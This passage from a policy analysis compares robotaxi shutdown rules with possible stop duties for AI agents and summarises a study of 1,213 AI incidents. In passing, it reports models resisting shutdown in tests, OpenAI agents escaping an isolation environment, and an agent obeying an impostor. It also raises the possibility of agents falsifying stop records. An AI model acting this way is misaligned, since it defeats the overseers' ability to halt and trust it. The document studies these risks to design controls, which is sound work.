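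0.9999 × 0.18 + 0.0001 × 100 ≈ 0.19

Waymo's results in construction zones may be very different from its overall 81% reduction in injury crashes, but they would barely change that average.

Injury statistics also leave out near misses. Waymo emphasised that the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions, but that also means it adds nothing to the injury count. A car that speeds past a road crew creates the same risk whether or not a worker steps into its path.

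The average is relevant instead to deciding how much of the service to suspend. If Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, suspending the whole service would put many passengers into more dangerous cars. That is a good reason for the DMV to close only the freeways to Waymo and leave its city service running. To defend the freeway service, Waymo would need to publish how many closures its cars passed correctly, because eleven entries in 500 closures would be a much worse record than eleven in 500,000.

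### What a restart decision should specify

A restart decision should specify the fault, how the fix is tested, who judges the result, the stages of the restart and what would trigger a new stop. The table gives one possible version for Waymo's freeway service and one for the office's purchasing agent.

| | Freeway service | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Any entry into a closed lane, whatever the cause | Any purchase outside the office's instructions |
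| Test of the fix | A set number of varied closures with no entry | The orders that went wrong, plus many new ones, with payments switched off |
| Judge | The DMV, with all the test results | Someone in the office who did not set up the agent |
| Stages of return | Specialist at the wheel; empty cars in one area; passengers there; other areas | Price comparisons only; orders with approval; small orders alone; normal limits |
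| New stop | One entry returns the fleet to specialists at the wheel | One wrong payment suspends the card automatically |

How much testing is enough depends on the error rate Waymo is willing to accept. If a car wrongly enters a fraction *p* of the closures it meets, the chance that it passes *n* of them without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For this to fall below 5%, *n* has to be about 3 ÷ *p*. So to be 95% confident that the cars enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 closures in a row without an entry. These would have to be different closures, because a hundred cars with the same software passing the same row of cones is closer to one test than to a hundred.

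One entry per 1,000 closures may be far too many. If the fleet met 50 closures a day, a car would drive into one about every 20 days. A limit of one in 100,000 would be more reassuring, but proving it on the road at that pace would take 300,000 closures, or more than 16 years. Waymo would therefore have to rely largely on simulations and closed test tracks, and the judge would have to examine how closely these resemble real road works. For the same reason, a few weeks without an incident after a restart prove little. The autumn incidents in the published accounts began about 14 weeks after the cars first went back.

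Who judges the repair matters because a company loses money every day its service is closed. Waymo judged its own repair in the summer, but this time the DMV will decide, and it wants Waymo to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. That defines the fault more broadly than the June recall did, but the DMV has not published a pass mark. Publishing one would tell Waymo what it has to achieve and make it harder for officials to give in to pressure to reopen early.

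Restarting in stages limits the damage if the decision to restart was wrong. The DMV can restrict when and where robotaxis drive, so it could reopen freeways gradually, for example by allowing driving by day before driving at night, when crews often close lanes. The daytime stage would test the cars on few closures, so the DMV should count the closures they have passed as well as the weeks. Agents can return in stages too, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 did when selected organisations regained access before everyone else. A restarted agent's saved memory and instructions also need checking, because it could otherwise resume the faulty task.

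A strict trigger for a new stop will occasionally halt even a good service. With the purchasing agent, staff may have to place orders by hand for an afternoon, but Waymo may go weeks without freeway trips, which would tempt its managers to call each entry an isolated case. They should therefore agree on the trigger with the regulator before the cars go back, and the first entry should at least put specialists back behind the wheel while the company finds out what happened.

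## Which robotaxi rules carry over to AI agents

California can order robotaxis out of a burning street because the street has an address, the cars are physically there, and one company can reach them all. A rule like this carries over to AI agents if the facts it depends on are also true of agents, or can be made true without too much effort or expense. For example, number plates were introduced to make cars identifiable.

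To judge whether a robotaxi rule carries over to AI agents, a regulator can list what the rule depends on, check whether each item exists for the agents in question, and look for a substitute for any that is missing. The regulator should then be able to write the adapted rule as a duty that specifies who must act, what they must do and by when. If nobody can write it that way, the comparison with robotaxis is only an analogy.

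Which robotaxi rules carry over depends on who runs the agents. In the simplest case, one company runs the model, the servers and the harness, which is the software that turns the model's output into actions. In another, a deployer pays to use the company's model over the internet but writes its own harness, so the company produces the output and the deployer's software acts on it. A model can also be open-weight, meaning its learned parameters are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without contacting the developer again.

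### What the robotaxi rules depend on

| Condition | Robotaxis | Agents run by one company | Agents that deployers build on its model | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can see and count the units | Yes | Yes, with searchable records | Partly; the company sees requests and the deployer sees actions | No |
| Each unit has a known operator | Yes | Yes, though a victim may not know who it is | Two parties share the role | Sometimes, if a cloud company knows its customer |
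| Each unit has a location | Yes | No, but each action reaches a particular service | Same | Same |
| An authority can withdraw a permit | Yes | No such permit in the United States | No, but the company can close the deployer's account | No |
| Stopping is usually safer than continuing | Yes, away from busy traffic | Depends on the task; the company can save the work first | Depends on the task; the company can't see what is half done | Depends on the task |
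| The machine does not work against the stop | Yes | Uncertain, but the company controls the harness and servers | Uncertain, but the deployer controls the harness | Uncertain, and only whoever runs the copy controls it |

A model company may receive a thousand requests a minute from one account without knowing whether they come from a thousand agents or just one. Agents' identities are also transient, as Reid and colleagues point out, so an instance that did harm at noon may no longer exist an hour later.

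Dividing the operator's role can assign a duty to the wrong party. Under the EU AI Act, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it generally takes over the provider's duties. The original provider must then cooperate with that company and give it technical access, mainly so that it can comply with the Act. Perez observes that the company now obliged to act may have less power to halt the system than the original provider. The California DMV has divided the role more carefully, adding the term "end user" for someone who owns or leases a driverless car but did not make its driving system, to keep that person's responsibilities separate from the manufacturer's.

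The largest gap is the lack of a permit. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to new models, but the relevant section does not authorise mandatory licensing. A model company can close a deployer's account, with much the same effect as withdrawing a permit, but the company makes that decision, not a regulator.

Open-weight models fail most of the conditions. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models while they run. Commercial technology already existed for fifteen, but Ansari considers them ready only where the deployer cooperates and the user is not too capable. Further training can remove restrictions built into a model, and none of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable state that deployed the model itself. Restrictions on the platform that serves a model can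 survive retraining, but a copy on somebody's own computer has no such platform.

Some models have resisted shutdown in tests. This weakens the robotaxi rules that rely on the vehicle's own software to follow commands or report accurately, namely remote immobilisation, the order to leave an area and the continuous monitoring of each car's status. It has little effect on the duty to answer a telephone or on a regulator's power to withdraw a permit. The remedy for agents is to put the stop mechanism outside the model. Perez points out that a model's output has no effect until the surrounding software executes it, so an operator can cancel a credential or cut a connection whatever the model produces. This works only if the agent can't bypass the controls, and the OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face in July had escaped from an environment meant to isolate them.

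### Escalators, process plants, railways and robotaxis

Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop. The simplest is a red button like the one on an escalator. Trained operators have to shut down a process plant, such as a refinery, in a set order, because cutting the power while materials are hot, under pressure or reacting can cause the explosion the shutdown was meant to prevent.

A railway needs coordination because a stopped train endangers the one behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the guard of a stopped train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rails to warn the next driver. On current trains, a passenger who pulls the alarm between stations alerts the driver, who decides where to stop.

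Perez's fourth kind is agentic AI, in which several parties each control part of the system. Halting one part can leave the others running, and the system may act against attempts to stop it.

Robotaxis are most like railways. In both, a stopped vehicle blocks others, the person who sees the danger usually can't stop the vehicle safely, and a message has to reach someone who can. Railway passengers have also experienced the communication failure that robotaxi passengers experienced in Wuhan. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage of a London Underground train at Holland Park station. Passengers pulled the alarm, and it worked, but nobody told them so. They saw no response and could not open the doors, and about 13 of them climbed out onto the track.

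Perez puts all AI agents in the fourth group, but that seems too broad. If one company runs the model, the harness and the servers, and its agents use only its own systems, stopping them is more like shutting down a process plant. The company can reach every part, and the difficulty is shutting the parts down in the right order. Control is divided when deployers build their own agents or when agents act on other people's systems. The robotaxi rules should therefore work best for agents that one company fully controls, and need the most changes for the others.

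### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez's study of past incidents helps show whether the authority to stop a system or the technical means to do so is usually missing. Perez started with 1,480 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, and used 80 to develop the coding rules. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then independently coded the other 1,400. Excluding 187 entries in which AI was incidental to the harm left 1,213.

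For each incident, the models recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Withdrawing a product after the harm was done did not count as a stop. Where their answers differed, Perez decided the case personally or applied rules fixed in advance.

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80%. Of the 241 stops, only 32 came from a technical cutoff inside the system. Companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers such as platforms were responsible for the other 209.

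In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody could have used an existing one. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody had provided for it. Perez divided these by what was missing:

| Type of incident | Legal or institutional authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| Agentic system, any harm | 5 | 30 |

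These figures include too few incidents involving software agents to show that agents in data centres need better off-switches more than people need a right to use them. Perez counts self-driving cars as agentic, and of the 30 agentic incidents that lacked technical means, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents.

"Technical means" also includes the ability to detect a hazard, not just a switch. One of Perez's examples is a Tesla on Autopilot that drove under a white lorry in 2016 because its cameras did not distinguish the trailer from the bright sky. The car needed to detect the lorry in time, and neither a regulator's power to halt the fleet nor a button for remote staff would have enabled it to do so.

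The figure for informational harms depends heavily on a coding rule. Perez classified deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as cases of missing legal authority, reasoning that what was mainly missing was a duty to take the material down. Someone who thinks platforms can't reliably detect such content would classify many of these gaps as technical.

The coding is uncertain too. The two models agreed in 80% of incidents on what stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, mostly choosing difficult or serious ones, and five needed changing. The main result is more robust, since resolving the disputed cases the other way raises the share without a stop to about 86%. But the database probably omits many stops that prevented harm without attracting attention.

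About a third of the agentic systems (32%) were stopped, compared with 18% of the systems with no autonomy. This is encouraging for the robotaxi precedent, but Perez can't say why the rates differ. One possible reason is that many of the agentic systems were vehicles, which regulators already had the power to suspend.

### The emergency line carries over

California's staffed line depends on a known operator that can find and halt the unit in question. A company that runs its own agents can meet both conditions if its records are good enough. The duty could read:

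> A company whose model serves more than a set number of agents must staff an emergency line at all hours. Staff must answer within 30 seconds and, within 15 minutes, tell the caller whether the company's records show its agents using the accounts or addresses reported. If the records show this and the report is credible, staff must pause those agents within five more minutes and confirm the pause to the caller.

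The 15 minutes is a guess at what well-organised records would allow. OpenAI took four days to trace the July intrusion to its own test, so some companies would have to improve a lot to meet it. But the duty sets deadlines for finding and pausing the agents, and doing that helps a victim more than a quick answer does.

The caller doesn't have to be a public official. California's rules for oil refineries let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, while the qualified operator in charge of the unit can order one. Similarly, anyone with evidence of harm could report an agent, and trained staff could decide whether to shut it down. Leaving the decision to staff also guards against impostors. In one case that Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the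 owner's.

When a deployer builds its own agent, the model company can stop answering requests from the deployer's account, but the deployer's harness may still carry out instructions it has already received. Each deployer should therefore give the model company an emergency contact. Requiring every deployer to staff its own emergency line around the clock would be excessive, because keeping even one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five full-time employees, more than many small businesses have.

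Nobody can provide such a line for all copies of an open-weight model. A cloud company could provide one for the copies on its servers, but the developer could not switch off copies that other people run.

### The area ban becomes a ban from a service

For agents, the website or account they act on can take the place of the street. A concrete duty might be:

> When a hospital, bank, utility or emergency service reports that agents are disrupting its website, every business that runs agents must, within two minutes, block them from making new connections to the named addresses. The block lasts for the time stated, up to 24 hours. An agent may finish a payment or record change it has already started. After five minutes, the business must report how many of its agents are still connected.

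This duty has to fall on whoever runs the harness, because the harness makes the connections. If a deployer built the agent, the deployer runs the harness, and a hospital can't call thousands of deployers during an emergency. It could reach them all through a shared list that every harness checked once a minute. But a false entry could cut a hospital off from every compliant agent at once, so somebody would have to verify each request before adding it to the list.

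Limiting the right to essential services makes sense because other businesses have commercial reasons to keep agents out. A shop might declare an emergency to block agents that compare its prices with a rival's. Ordinary litigation over such disputes is too slow for emergencies. When LinkedIn blocked the company hiQ from collecting data on its site, the litigation lasted more than five years.

Enforcement would also need to change. Robotaxi companies that break an area ban may face permit restrictions or suspension, according to a DMV statement quoted in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Agent operators have no permit to lose, so the penalty would have to be a fine. People who run open-weight models to do harm would ignore the list, so the hospital would still need its own defences against them.

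### Graduated restrictions need a new legal power

The DMV can impose restrictions because it controls the permit. For agent companies, a legislature would have to create the power directly:

> A company that serves a model above a set size must be able to separately withdraw any tool it provides, any customer's access and any model version, and must demonstrate this to the regulator twice a year. If the regulator finds an imminent hazard, it may order any of these withdrawals. The order must describe the fault and what the company has to show before the regulator lifts the order. The order lapses after 14 days unless the regulator renews it on new evidence.

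The twice-yearly demonstration would help avoid another order that a company can obey only by shutting down everything. The time limit protects the company and also makes the regulator check whether a partial measure is working.

This version only partly covers agents that deployers build. The model company can withdraw a version or close an account, but it can't remove a payment tool that the deployer connected. Without a similar power over large deployers, the regulator would have to cut off a deployer's whole service to deal with one tool.

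Graduated restrictions do not carry over to open-weight models. Sites that distribute these models could stop offering a dangerous version, but Perez found that none of the surveyed laws and standards targeted those sites. Even if a law did, anyone who had already downloaded the model would still have it.

### Immobilisation reports should count different failures

A robotaxi that stops in traffic is itself a problem, so the DMV learns something useful by counting immobilised cars. An agent that gets stuck usually just leaves its work undone. An agent that keeps going when it should stop is more dangerous, and a direct copy of the robotaxi rule would not detect it.

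The DMV has already had to replace a poor measure. It used to make companies report every time a test car left autonomous mode, including when the driver took over as a precaution. The department concluded that these reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. It now asks about takeovers in which a malfunction had prevented the system from driving reliably. Agent reports should make the same distinction:

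> Each quarter, a company must report the cases in which a person or an automatic limit halted an agent because it was causing harm or acting outside its instructions. For each cause, the company must give the number of instances, the model version, the times of the first harmful action, the discovery and the halt, and any irreversible effects. A company with no cases must say so.

Grouping the cases by cause keeps the reports manageable. If a company's agents complete a million tasks a day and the company halts one task in 10,000, it will have about 9,000 halts a quarter. Reports would also record the successful stops that news-based databases miss. The times should come from records that the agent can't alter, since an agent that works against a stop might also falsify them.

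With these changes, the rule can carry over to companies that run their own agents and to large deployers. It can't work for private users of open-weight models, whom no regulator can identify. Quarterly reports also come too late to stop anything. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that after-the-fact supervision becomes ineffective for managing risk when companies use autonomous AI. That is a good reason to also require faster notice of serious incidents, but regulators still need the quarterly figures to see which faults recur.

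### Whether another industry is a better model

The best argument for the robotaxi precedent is that it comes from experience with the same basic arrangement, in which one company runs thousands of AI-controlled units on shared software. Robotaxi companies have already had long telephone queues, mass stalls and a fault that returned after a repair, and an agent company could have all of these problems. The most capable agents also run mainly on the servers of a few large companies, and for those companies most of the conditions hold or have a workable substitute.

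The best argument against applying robotaxi rules to AI agents is that California controls who may operate robotaxis, while nothing similar limits who may run an agent. In June 2026, only six companies had permits to test without a driver, so the DMV was dealing with a few firms it knew. Strict duties on large AI companies could also push some customers towards open-weight models that the duties don't cover.

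AI agents can also do more than robotaxis. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rules built around a discrete model or system will probably miss risks that arise from how people use agents. A robotaxi permit can describe the roads and weather in which a car may drive because driving is all it does, whereas an agent that loses access to one tool may try another. It also helps that engineers design current autonomous vehicles to be defensive, as *Relational Archetypes* (2026) notes when comparing them with AI agents.

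Aviation is probably a better precedent for agents that deployers build, because there too the manufacturer is separate from the many companies that use its product. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the aircraft on March 13, 2019, before anyone had established the cause. Planes already in the air could continue to their next planned landing. The order covered every American airline that flew the aircraft. It ended 20 months later, once the agency had specified the repairs each plane needed before flying again. A similar order for agents would name a model version and apply to every deployer that used it.

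But the American grounding came three days after the second crash, which would be far too slow for many agent failures. Airlines can also use their own engineers and flight data to question the manufacturer, while deployers of AI agents can't inspect the models they rent.

Trading halts are a better fit when agents from many companies act in one market. For most of the trading day, American stock exchanges will pause share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. The exchange doesn't need to know who caused the fall, or whether people or programs placed the orders, so the pause would work on open-weight agents too. But a trading halt requires a central marketplace, which most of the internet lacks. Perez proposes a related safeguard, a compulsory delay before certain actions become final. For example, a bank could hold a large transfer for an hour,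 no matter who ran the agent that requested it.

Computer security is the closest precedent for open-weight models, because defenders there have long dealt with freely copied programs that nobody can recall. Containing the Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in November 2008, took voluntary cooperation among antivirus companies, internet domain registries and service providers. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

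A law could require cloud companies to check who rents their servers and to cut off customers whose agents are attacking others. Ansari warns that such checks are harder when customers run models than when they train them, because the requests are small, numerous and often automated. If an agent runs on a private computer, not even a cloud company can cut it off, so its victims have to block its connections, cancel stolen passwords and ask banks to hold payments.
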